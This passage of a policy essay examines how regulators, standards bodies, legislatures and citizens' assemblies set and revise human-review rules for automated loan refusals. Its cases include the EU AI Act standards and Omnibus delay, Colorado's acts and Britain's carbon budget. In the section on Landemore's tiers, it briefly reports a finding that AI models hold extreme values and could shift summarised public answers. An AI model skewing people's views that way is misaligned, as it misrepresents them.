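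NICE still judges the evidence on each medicine and makes the recommendation. It also keeps considerable discretion over how to apply the range, according to *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the health economics research group OHE. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, NICE has lost goal independence but kept most of its instrument independence. NICE's leaders publicly accepted that an elected government should decide how much to spend. In July 2026 the government published economic growth goals that it had agreed with NICE, which may give NICE more to consider in its work.

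In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) argue that the threshold was already too high. They cite estimates that the NHS produces one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends on existing services. At that rate, £1 million yields about 77 QALYs. The same sum spent on a medicine at the new upper limit yields about 29, so patients as a whole lose about 48. NICE set the old range by its own judgement in its early years, so that range wasn't based on such estimates either.

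NICE also expected the higher thresholds to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year, on top of about 70. The manufacturers' association later estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Neither figure accounts for the patients who lose out when other services get less money.

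Whether this was capture depends first on how one defines the public interest. If the NHS exists to produce as much health as it can from its budget, the new threshold moves policy away from that aim and towards the interests of drug companies. The government can reply that exports and jobs are in the public interest too. It is also hard to establish that the companies caused the increase, because the US government applied pressure at the same time. And Carpenter and Moss use the word "capture" only for consistent or repeated influence, whereas this was one increase. However, ministers keep the new power, so a company that wants another increase now has to persuade a politician rather than an expert body with published methods. Dearden (2026) announced in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* that campaigners had gone to court over the deal.

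The case raises a problem for the view that politicians should choose the goals and experts the means. Britain moved towards that arrangement, and ministers used it to trade health spending for tariff relief. A minister who could set the share of loan refusals that people review might lower it to attract a data centre. Voters could hold the minister responsible only if they knew about the bargain. A law could therefore require ministers to publish an estimate of who would lose before they changed the share, and require parliament to vote on the share itself. Several respondents to the NICE consultation asked for such an estimate.

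### Lobbyists and election money

Legislators deal with lobbyists openly and often need them, since a member of parliament may have one assistant to cover everything from farming to AI. The effect of the lobbying is harder to establish. The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, which Corporate Europe Observatory counts as a victory for industry. But the Commission's first draft, published in 2021, already allowed this, so if lobbying produced the provision, it did so before legislators had voted on anything.

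In the United States, companies and investors can also give unlimited sums to political committees that campaign independently of candidates. Leading the Future, funded partly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favours light national rules over separate state laws. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. These sums come to $210 million, but they are not final totals for the 2026 elections because they date from early in the campaign and mix money raised with money promised.

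New York may be a test of whether such money changes laws. In June 2025, the state legislature passed the RAISE Act, on the safety of the most advanced AI models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In November, Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act who was running for Congress. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

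The order of events is consistent with campaign money having weakened the act, but doesn't prove it. Companies had also lobbied the governor directly, the changes brought the act closer to an existing Californian law, and the White House was threatening states that regulated AI. Nobody appears to have shown that election spending changed this act or any other AI bill. Spending could also lead legislators to drop ideas after seeing what happened to Bores. This effect could be large but very hard to detect, because there would be no earlier draft to compare with the final law.

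The record is better in Colorado, where business groups had sought a delay and then helped negotiate the replacement act, because several versions of the text survive. Legislatures could make it easier to compare versions of a bill by publishing who proposed each amendment and which lobbyists met its sponsor. Rapid disclosure of donors would help voters judge political advertising. Neither measure would stop a company from threatening to spend money. A limit on donations might, but American courts have largely ruled out such limits for independent political committees.

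### Sponsors, briefings and what happens afterwards

Companies can't build relationships with the members of a citizens' assembly years in advance, because nobody knows who the members will be. Members don't need money for a re-election campaign, and most return to their ordinary jobs after a few weekends. A lobbyist is therefore more likely to influence an assembly through the people who fund it, write its question, prepare its briefing and choose its witnesses.

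The industry-wide forum on AI agents, which had Meta and other companies as partners, asked how people should use agents but not whether they should. It also treated participants as users, so nobody asked them whether someone turned down by a bank's agent should be able to demand a human decision. Intentionally or not, this framing narrowed the result in the companies' favour.

The companies do not appear to have dictated the answers, since participants were cautious about medical and financial agents, which companies would presumably like to sell. The companies had more power afterwards, when each could decide which findings to use. They had the same freedom after Meta's earlier forum on chatbots.

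Industry involvement doesn't guarantee lenient recommendations. IPPOSI, which ran the Irish health jury, includes industry among its members, but the jurors' question allowed them to say no, and they called for a regulator and for a choice of care without AI.

A company that sponsors a citizens' assembly could limit its own influence by paying into a common fund and letting a board on which its critics have equal weight set the question. Assembly members could also have the right to reword the question and call witnesses the organisers hadn't invited. A board of opposing interests can still agree on options that suit both sides but leave out something the public would want. South Korea's pension stakeholders may have done this when they offered only two replacement rates.

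Companies can also wait for the recommendations and then lobby the government that has to act on them. France's climate convention proposed an extra tax on new cars weighing more than 1,400 kilograms. After carmakers objected, the government set the threshold at 1,800 kilograms, which spared most of the cars the members had wanted to tax. But the finance ministry had its own worries about jobs in car factories, so it might have weakened the tax without their lobbying.

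Lobbying explains less of parliament's decision to weaken the convention members' limit on domestic flights. Parliament chose two and a half hours, a figure the government had already used in spring 2020 as a condition of its rescue loans to Air France, before the convention adopted its proposals. Macron also had a reason apart from lobbying to reject the lower motorway speed limit, which was unpopular with drivers.

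A government could make later lobbying easier to detect by promising to publish, for each recommendation it changes, its reasons and a list of the interest groups it met. If the French government had done this for the car tax, outsiders could have compared the carmakers' arguments with the ministry's.

There is less evidence on assemblies than on the other routes. Hardly any assembly has had the power to bind companies, so lobbyists have had little reason to spend money on one. If forty people could decide what share of loan refusals every bank in a country had to review, lenders would have a strong reason to find out their names, pay for advertising in their towns and fund the research that the assembly's witnesses cite. Organisers could keep the names private until the final vote and require members to report any approach. These rules would make it harder for lobbyists to reach members,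 but the secrecy would also hinder journalists trying to check whether any lobbyist had done so.

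## How fast each route can revise a target

Even if a lender fails to weaken a rule on human review, the rule can become weak if nobody updates it. The software changes, reviewers stop catching its mistakes, and a target that a parliament or regulator chose carefully no longer protects applicants much. The revision lag measures how long this lasts.

### Where the time goes

A revision has five stages: someone notices that the old target no longer works, a body with the power to change it decides to act, and that body deliberates, adopts a new text and waits for it to take effect. In the invented case of the lending software, reviewers become useless in January 2027 and a better rule takes effect in July 2029. Nine of those thirty months might pass before auditors find the problem, three before the regulator agrees to reopen the rule, eight while it collects evidence and drafts, four during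 adoption, and six while lenders train their staff. A faster vote would shorten only the adoption stage, so it would save four months at most.

Noticing that a target needs revising may well take longest, because loan applicants rarely learn that a refusal was wrong and the lender has little reason to check. This delay is also hard to measure, since nobody records when a rule went out of date. The cases below therefore start with a public act, such as a request or a proposal, and probably understate the full delay.

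| Route | Case | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | First standard cited under the AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | Official Journal, October 2026 | 41 months |
| Standards body | Human oversight standard | Same request, May 2023 | Unfinished in December 2026 | 43 months so far |
| Regulator | Colorado's rules on human review | Second act signed, May 2026 | Rules adopted, November 2026 | 6 months |
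| Regulator, on ministers' orders | NICE's threshold for medicines | Trade deal, December 2025 | New regulations in effect, March 2026 | 4 months |
| Legislature | Colorado's replacement act | First act passed, May 2024 | Second act takes effect, January 2027 | 32 months |
| Legislature | EU postponement of high-risk duties | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| Citizens' panel | South Korea's reactors | Committee begins work, July 2017 | Final vote, October 2017 | 3 months |
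| Citizens' panel, then parliament | South Korea's pensions | Options settled, March 2024 | New rates begin, January 2026 | 22 months |
| Citizens' assembly, then parliament | France's climate convention | First meeting, October 2019 | Climate act, August 2021 | 22 months |

The type of body explains only part of the difference in speed. Some of these bodies were writing a rule for the first time, which usually takes longer than changing one. NICE had kept its standard range for more than twenty years before ministers changed it in four months. Delay was also costly or unlawful in the quickest cases, but not in most of the others. Colorado's attorney general had a statutory deadline, and a building site sat idle while the South Korean reactor panel deliberated.

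Citizens usually took less time to deliberate than governments and parliaments took to act on their proposals. French members finished their proposals in about nine months, and the government and parliament then took fourteen months to pass the act. The South Korean pension panel studied for three weeks and debated for four days, but parliament took eleven months after the panel's vote to pass a law.

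### Three and a half years for one standard

The European AI standards show how delay in one body can spread to another. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the drafters had to start from an unfinished law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service still updates, gives the original deadline as April 2025. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed it. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

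The boards that oversee the two organisations' work then took emergency measures. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, ETUC reported. Two weeks later they told the committee to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the latest drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its formal vote after a successful public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

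A small group can write faster than a large committee, but it favours people who have the time to take part, and those people often work for large companies. The working groups still saw each draft and could comment. The pause on new projects also prevented the committee from responding to problems that nobody foresaw in 2023.

The quality management draft soon showed the limits of these measures. When its enquiry closed in January 2026, too few countries had voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. National bodies and others sent 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to settle disputes over them. Because the enquiry had failed, the draft needed a formal vote after all, which closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*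 (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July. It began to give firms legal protection on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation.

EN 18286 changes little for human control, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "this standard changes everything". The standard covers how providers organise their governance and documentation. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from December, notes that the presumption of conformity covers only the Act's article on quality management. A company that sells loan software could comply fully with the standard and still not know how many refusals a person has to review.

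EN 18286 is still the only standard the Commission has cited under the Act. The committee has also published a standard on the skills of AI ethicists and several technical reports, but these carry no presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité's July list shows that standards on human oversight, risk management, logging, transparency, bias, data quality and cybersecurity are still under development. The risk management draft went to enquiry in May (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

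The oversight text has moved slowly. In early 2026 it was part of a longer draft, also covering logging and transparency, that the working group had already sent to the Commission. The committee later split that draft into three, and the oversight part became public in August. Nobody appears to have published the result of the enquiry. The quality management standard was cited about nine months after its failed enquiry. If the oversight draft took as long from the end of the German comment period in October, the Commission would cite it in about July 2027.

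### The Omnibus

The Act's duties for hiring and lending systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards setting out the technical detail were not ready, and several countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the duties. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) gives both delays as reasons for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the duties.

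The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its version would have started the high-risk duties once standards or other help were available, or on a final date if that took too long. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Their talks broke down on 28 April 2026 over AI in products such as machinery, and they reached a deal on 7 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

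| Systems | Old start date | New start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A private committee's missed deadlines thus gave lenders sixteen more months without a duty of human oversight, which rewards delay. Some committee members had already suspected that companies wanted the argument over quality management to last longer, and a start date that depended on the standards would have given companies another reason to slow the work. Fixed dates remove much of that reason because the duties will apply even if the oversight standard is unfinished, but they also prevent the duties from starting early if the standards are ready ahead of time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*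 (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, though legislators could move the date again.

For some applicants, the lag can continue past the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A bank could install loan software in November 2027 and run it for years without the Act's oversight requirements applying.

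### Six doublings between two acts

AI systems change while a target is being revised. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months.

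Over a lag *L*, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. The 24 months between Colorado's two acts span six doublings at four months each, a factor of 64. If models could manage one-hour tasks when legislators passed the first act, their successors would be able to manage tasks of eight working days by the second. With a doubling time of 89 days, the factor is nearly 300. These two published growth rates give factors that differ more than fourfold, so either figure is only a rough estimate.

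METR (May 2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few tasks that long. A 64-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean that a rule on refused loans is 64 times more out of date, since much credit scoring takes a fraction of a second. If a bank replaces its scoring formula with a slightly better one, the right share of files to review may not change.

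As agents take on longer tasks, one might handle a whole application, choosing which bank statements to request, questioning the applicant and writing up the file. Colorado's second act requires a reviewer to consider the available, relevant primary evidence, which works well if a clerk collected it. If the agent collected it, a reviewer could read every page and still miss a payslip that the agent never requested. The act's wording would then need to change, though the required share of reviews might not. Rules that specify a result, such as how many wrongful refusals a review must catch, should last longer than rules that describe a way of working.

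### Review dates and expiry dates

A fixed review date makes somebody decide whether to act, so it mainly affects the second stage of the lag. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider each year whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses need updating. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes a Commission report on that question, which identifies uses the Act might cover in future. But a required review need not lead to any change. The EPA must review its air-quality standards at least every five years, yet its annual limit for fine particles stayed at 15 micrograms for fifteen years. Officials could also start to treat a yearly review as routine and copy last year's conclusion.

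A sunset clause is harder to ignore, because the rule lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, most of them about surveillance, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. But the ban on certain semi-automatic weapons that Congress passed in 1994 lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

If a right to human review expires, lenders who dislike it only have to block a vote to renew it, but if an exemption from review expires, they have to persuade legislators to restore it. A legislature that wanted to protect applicants would therefore put sunset clauses on the exemptions and leave the right permanent. Colorado did something similar with enforcement. Companies there usually get 60 days to fix a violation, but that grace period ends in 2030.

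### Changing an annex without changing the law

Legislators can also let another body amend part of a law. The AI Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, and the Commission can add a use if it falls within the areas already listed and poses at least as much risk as the existing uses. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period, so it avoids years of negotiation.

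The Commission can use this power to change only some parts of the Act. It could add a new kind of hiring software to the annex, but it couldn't raise the number of people who must confirm a biometric match from two to three, because that number is in Article 14, which only a full amendment can change. A legislature that delegated the power to change such numbers would shorten the lag, but it would also let officials decide how much human control is enough.

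Treaties can include similar powers. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the rich countries and most of the developing countries present. The change binds every member about six months later, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries ratify. Governments negotiating on autonomous weapons could adopt the same faster procedure for revisions if they manage to agree on a first treaty.

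### Triggers

A trigger starts a revision when a measurement crosses a threshold, which directly addresses the problem of noticing that a target needs revising. The AI Act's simple trigger presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has high-impact capabilities, and extra duties apply to such models. Training computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. The threshold therefore needs revising too, and the Commission can change it. A threshold set at forty-hour tasks would have a different weakness, since METR can't yet measure reliably above sixteen hours.

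For human review, a regulator could measure the reviewers instead. Suppose that each quarter it plants 100 refusals it knows are wrong among their files. Reviewers normally catch 60%, as in the invented example of the lender, and the regulator must reopen the rule if they catch fewer than 50. If their true rate is still 60%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% in any one quarter but nearly 30% over five years. If their true rate falls to 45%, the regulator has about an 82% chance of detecting the drop in the first quarter. With only 20 planted files and the same 50% threshold, the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 13% a quarter.

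This would cut the time taken to notice the problem in the example from nine months to about three. Lenders could defeat it by learning to recognise the planted files, so the regulator would have to make them closely resemble real ones. An alarm would also only start a discussion. To shorten the later stages as well, a legislature could decide beforehand what happens when the line is crossed, for instance that lenders must double the time per file until a new rule takes effect, but it would have to guess the right response years ahead.

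### Assemblies that never close

An ordinary citizens' assembly dissolves after its report, so revising its recommendation means finding a commissioning body, a budget and new members. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI still appears to be waiting for a citizens' assembly, a year after it first asked for one.

The German-speaking community of Belgium, with fewer than 80,000 people, made its system of citizens' assemblies permanent in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for eighteen months, chooses topics for separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot. A third of the council is replaced every six months, so new members always serve alongside experienced ones. The regional parliament must discuss recommendations with the members of the assembly that made them and give reasons for rejecting any, and the council tracks what happens to them afterward. Such a council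 could read a regulator's test results twice a year and call an assembly on human review without waiting for a minister.

Brussels has had a permanent assembly on climate since 2023. Members of each panel help choose the next panel's topic and monitor the government's response. An assembly devoted to one subject suits a target that needs regular attention, whereas East Belgium's council has to weigh AI against care homes, schools and housing.

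Neither arrangement speeds up adoption, which politicians still control. After the Brussels election of June 2024, the parties took more than a year to form a regional government, and a caretaker cabinet can do little with new recommendations. A permanent council also gives lobbyists more time to identify and approach its members. Each new panel still has to learn the subject from the beginning, so East Belgium's design shortens the wait for an assembly to start much more than it shortens the assembly itself.

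### Rules that can only tighten

A target that is easier to change is also easier to loosen. The EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act and eight months to postpone its high-risk duties. In 2025, Colorado's legislators could not agree on a replacement for their first AI act, but they agreed in a short special session to delay it. Missing standards were a good reason for the European delay, and a postponement is simpler to write than a new law. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Still, whenever a target is open to revision, a lender that wants less review will argue for it, and few refused applicants will take part.

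A one-way rule lets the setter raise the level of protection but not lower it. In January 2001, the US Department of Energy raised the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners by 30%. The next administration tried to cut the increase to 20%. A federal appeals court blocked the change in 2004 because the statute forbids the department from weakening an efficiency standard it has issued. The AI Act has a milder rule for its annex. The Commission may remove a use only if doing so doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

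Such a rule assumes that more of the protected thing is always better, which is doubtful for human review. In the invented example, reviewers rescued thirty applicants out of 1,000 refusals and wrongly reversed twenty. Suppose that better software cuts the lender's wrongful refusals from fifty to five. Reviewers now rescue three people but still approve twenty bad loans, so reviewing every refusal is worthwhile only if

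3*a* > 20*b* + 1,000*c*.

Even if reviews cost nothing, a wrongful refusal would have to be nearly seven times as bad as a bad loan, ten times the earlier threshold. A one-way rule would require the lender to keep reviewing all 1,000 files. People setting targets who foresee this may also start with a low level, since they could never reduce one that was too high.

A ban on loosening is easy to evade if it protects only one number. If the share of files under review may only rise, a lender can still cut the time per file from ten minutes to two. A less rigid version would let a regulator tighten the rule by itself, but relaxing it would require a vote in parliament after the results of the planted files were published. The lender with the better software could argue for fewer reviews, but would have to keep paying for all of them until parliament agreed.

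## Dividing the work between experts, citizens and legislators

If a regulator can tighten a rule alone but only parliament can relax it, two bodies already share the work. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a more general division, in which citizens choose society's aims and legislators, officials and experts work out the means. Christiano has voters do this by choosing between parties with different aims, but a citizens' assembly could also choose aims.

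This division of work gives experts a large role without claiming that knowledge entitles them to rule. It works only if experts pursue the aims citizens gave them, which most citizens can't check. Christiano's *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012) relies partly on people whose knowledge overlaps with the experts' for this checking. For example, a consumer lawyer who knows some statistics can question a regulator's statistician and explain the answers to applicants.

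A harder problem is that choosing the means also involves values. Suppose voters want no more than one wrongful loan refusal in a hundred to go uncorrected. A lender could hire more reviewers and charge every borrower slightly more. It could demand more documents, which would be hardest on people with irregular work. Or it could stop taking applications from towns where its records are poor, so that nobody there receives a refusal. An expert who chose among these options would also be deciding which people end up worse off.

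Christiano argues that citizens should also choose the trade-offs between aims, which helps if they can foresee them. Few voters would think to forbid a lender from withdrawing from a town, for example. Experts therefore have to report how each method would affect different people, and citizens need a chance to change their instructions afterwards.

Jonathan Pickering and Åsa Persson divide the work differently in *Democratising Planetary Boundaries* (2020). Planetary boundaries are estimates of how much pressure the environment can take before the risk of serious damage rises. Pickering and Persson separate these boundaries, which scientists assess, from targets, which people choose through political deliberation. They accept that values also affect the scientific work. For carbon dioxide, a 2015 version of the framework put the boundary at 350 parts per million, the cautious end of an uncertainty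 range that ran up to 450. Someone more tolerant of risk could have set the boundary higher on the same evidence.

The equivalent for refused loans might be the speed at which reviewers stop noticing mistakes. If tests showed that reviewers catch 60% of wrongful refusals when they spend ten minutes on a file and only 10% when they spend two (invented figures), experts could warn against two-minute reviews but would leave others to decide whether ten minutes was enough.

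### Britain's seventh carbon budget

Britain has combined expert advice, public deliberation and a parliamentary vote to set targets in another field, greenhouse gas emissions. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set caps on emissions, called carbon budgets, for each five-year period about twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends each cap. Ministers may choose another level but must publish their reasons.

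In February 2025 the committee recommended a cap of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, an average of 107 million tonnes a year. Emissions would be about 87% lower than in 1990. Beament (2026) explains in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that meeting the cap would require households to install heat pumps, switch to electric cars and eat less meat and dairy.

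The committee had also convened a citizens' panel of about two dozen people from the Birmingham area. They discussed how such changes could be fair and affordable for households, so they dealt mainly with how to meet the cap. The committee doesn't appear to have attributed any change in the figure of 535 million tonnes to the panel. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, did not mention the panel in the written statement that proposed the cap to Parliament (Miliband, 2026).

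Citizens had more visible influence on the previous budget. Climate Assembly UK, a group of 108 people convened by parliamentary committees, recommended in 2020 that people eat 20% to 40% less meat and dairy. The Climate Change Committee's main scenario that year assumed a 20% cut by 2030. The assembly also accepted growth of 25% to 50% in air passenger numbers by 2050, and the scenario assumed 25%. In both cases the experts chose the low end of the range, which meant the smallest change to diets but the tightest limit on flying. The assembly's ranges helped the experts judge which assumptions the public might tolerate, but the experts still had to pick a number.

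In *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero called the 2026 cap "science-led". Pickering and Persson's distinction shows why this is only partly right. Science can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause, but the government also defended the cap by citing bills, jobs and energy security, and its impact assessment compared several levels. Choosing a level meant weighing these considerations against each other.

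MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee also recommended accepting the advice. Their March 2026 report called fairness "fundamental" to the budget's legitimacy, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. They warned that the government could not take consent for granted if some people paid early while the benefits came later, and asked it to publish an assessment of which groups might bear disproportionate costs.

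Miliband laid the draft order before Parliament on 2 June. On 23 June, opponents in the House of Lords won a vote by 61 to 60 to add words of regret about energy prices and cuts in livestock, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Such words do not block an order. The House of Commons approved the order the next day by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that no Conservative or Reform UK member voted in favour.

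MPs approved the cap before they had seen the full plan for meeting it, because the Act requires the government to publish that plan afterwards. This sequence makes arguments over heat pumps less likely to lower the target, but it also lets MPs support a cap without saying who should pay for it.

The committee then has to report to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) reported that on the day of the Commons vote, the committee called for faster electrification to lower bills and improve energy security. A body that recommends a target and judges progress towards it has an interest in defending that target. But it doesn't run the policies, so it has little reason to hide their failure.

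### What a promise of repeal does to a long target

The Climate Change Act passed in 2008 with hardly any opposition in the Commons, and a Conservative government adopted the committee's advice on the sixth budget in 2021. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election, which is due by 2029, nine years before the seventh budget begins.

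The pledge shows that the procedure can't bind a later parliament, however carefully experts and citizens prepared the number. But the procedure does constrain ministers. Once Parliament has set a budget, they can change it only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must first get the committee's advice. A government that simply dislikes the budget therefore has to change the law, which is slower and more visible than ignoring a promise.

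Uncertainty about repeal can weaken a target long before any vote. A lender might put off training fifty reviewers for a rule that starts in 2032 if the opposition had promised to scrap it. More public deliberation could make a rule harder to repeal by building support beyond one party, but a panel of two dozen people is too small to do that by itself.

### Before and after an emergency

A citizens' assembly is well suited to deciding in advance what people value and how much risk they will accept, but not to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes specialised knowledge and often has to happen within hours. Some of the information about a failure could also help attackers, so sharing it with a hundred assembly members would be risky.

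If a bank's software suddenly refused every applicant from one district, engineers would have to find the fault, and a regulator might have to act the same day. A citizens' assembly could have recommended limits for such cases a year earlier, for example that the regulator may suspend automated refusals for up to two weeks but must then explain itself in public. After the emergency, another assembly could judge whether the regulator had kept to those limits. It would need access to the engineers' findings so that it didn't have to rely on the regulator's account alone.

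### Proposals for a citizens' say over frontier AI

The 2026 proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI are mostly about how fast companies should develop the most capable systems and what those systems may do. None sets a level of human control for a class of decisions, but several divide the work between experts and citizens.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators continuing access to its systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that independent evaluation is only half of what a slowdown needs. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its word, but companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. They want to add a global citizens'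 assembly, independent of companies and national governments, as a witness that all sides could believe.

They compare the race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory in which everyone does best by cooperating but each is safer alone if the others might give up. Say that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, it should do the same when

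4*p* > 3,

or when it is more than 75% confident. Evaluators and an assembly that raised its confidence from 60% to 80% would change its decision.

The argument fails if racing while the other country slows down is worth 5, because racing would then be better in every case and no amount of trust would help. Landemore and Tang deny that the countries are in this situation, a prisoner's dilemma, but the first official reactions make it hard to be sure. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece, describes how President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and China's foreign ministry criticised fearmongering. A government that doubts the danger won't value a shared slowdown highly, whatever it believes about its rival.

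Landemore has called for randomly selected citizens to help govern AI since at least 2023, when she wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with Andrew Sorota and Tang. By August 2026 she thought there might not be enough time for a full global assembly, so *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore 2026) proposes starting quickly and correcting the result later.

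| Tier | Who deliberates, and how | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | People answer questions from AI systems, through platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini | An interim draft within months, with results by region |
| Slower | People talk to one another online, with AI facilitators | A fuller text, with reasons that people have checked |
| Slowest | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly | A text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

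The fast tier could include a question about what AI should never be allowed to do, which is close to asking what humans should keep for themselves. But companies that sell AI would run it, and Landemore accepts that its legitimacy would be limited. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that many AI models express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries surveyed. A model summarising a billion answers could therefore shift them towards its own values. An early draft may also be hard to replace, because by the time the global assembly meets, companies will have trained models on it and governments will have quoted it.

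*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a national body of a hundred randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that describe how an AI model should behave, and the federal government would buy only models that follow one of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models perform under each constitution and could call the citizens back if AI capabilities changed.

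The members would choose among constitutions written by AI companies, research groups and petitioners. The same government centre would check submissions, help compile the briefing and recommend when to reopen a choice. This would give experts a good deal of influence over the aims as well as the means. The members could regain some of that influence if they could reject the whole list or demand a review themselves.

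The United Nations already divides this work between experts and governments. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes a scientific panel of 40 researchers that assesses the evidence and a Global Dialogue that is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. It launched a white paper around the time of the first Dialogue in July and published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

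A separate Global Citizens' Assembly began in 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson said in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that the assembly planned to start work on AI in early 2026, after first focusing on climate. Brazil and Ireland can help such a body get a hearing at the UN, but neither country controls a leading AI company.

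### Who would have to obey?

Nobody has given a global assembly a mandate. A national assembly can answer to the parliament that commissioned it, but no world parliament exists to commission a global one or reject its advice. Lafont's objection to blind deference is also stronger for a global assembly, because its members would decide for billions of people who had no vote on the arrangement. Landemore replies that many constitutions now regarded as legitimate began by excluding women and were corrected by later generations. That is a fair defence of starting with an imperfect text, but states backed those constitutions while they were being corrected.

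Enforcement is also difficult. Landemore expects a global text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments cite against violators. She admits that many signatories break the declaration daily. She also suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or supplies of advanced chips. That threat would work best against countries that depend on others for chips, and badly against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

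Governments may refuse to be bound even when their own companies want limits. According to Eunews, Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China. An assembly that recommended a longer pause would ask Washington to accept a risk that even a leading advocate of slowing down rejects. National rules on individual decisions avoid much of this problem, because a parliament can require every bank in the country to review the applications it refuses without waiting for other countries to agree.

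### An illustration: sharing out a rule on refused loans

In the following design, a regulator, an assembly of 100 people and a parliament are responsible for different parts of a rule on human review. The figures are invented, and no country is known to use this design.

| Choice | Who decides | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Parliament | The regulator reports which systems refuse people and how often; the assembly can propose additions |
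| Level | Parliament, voting on the assembly's proposal | The regulator estimates the results of each level |
| Test method | Regulator | Outside statisticians check it; the assembly can ask for tests on particular groups |
| Review date | Parliament, in the statute | The assembly advises how long people should have to live with an outdated rule |
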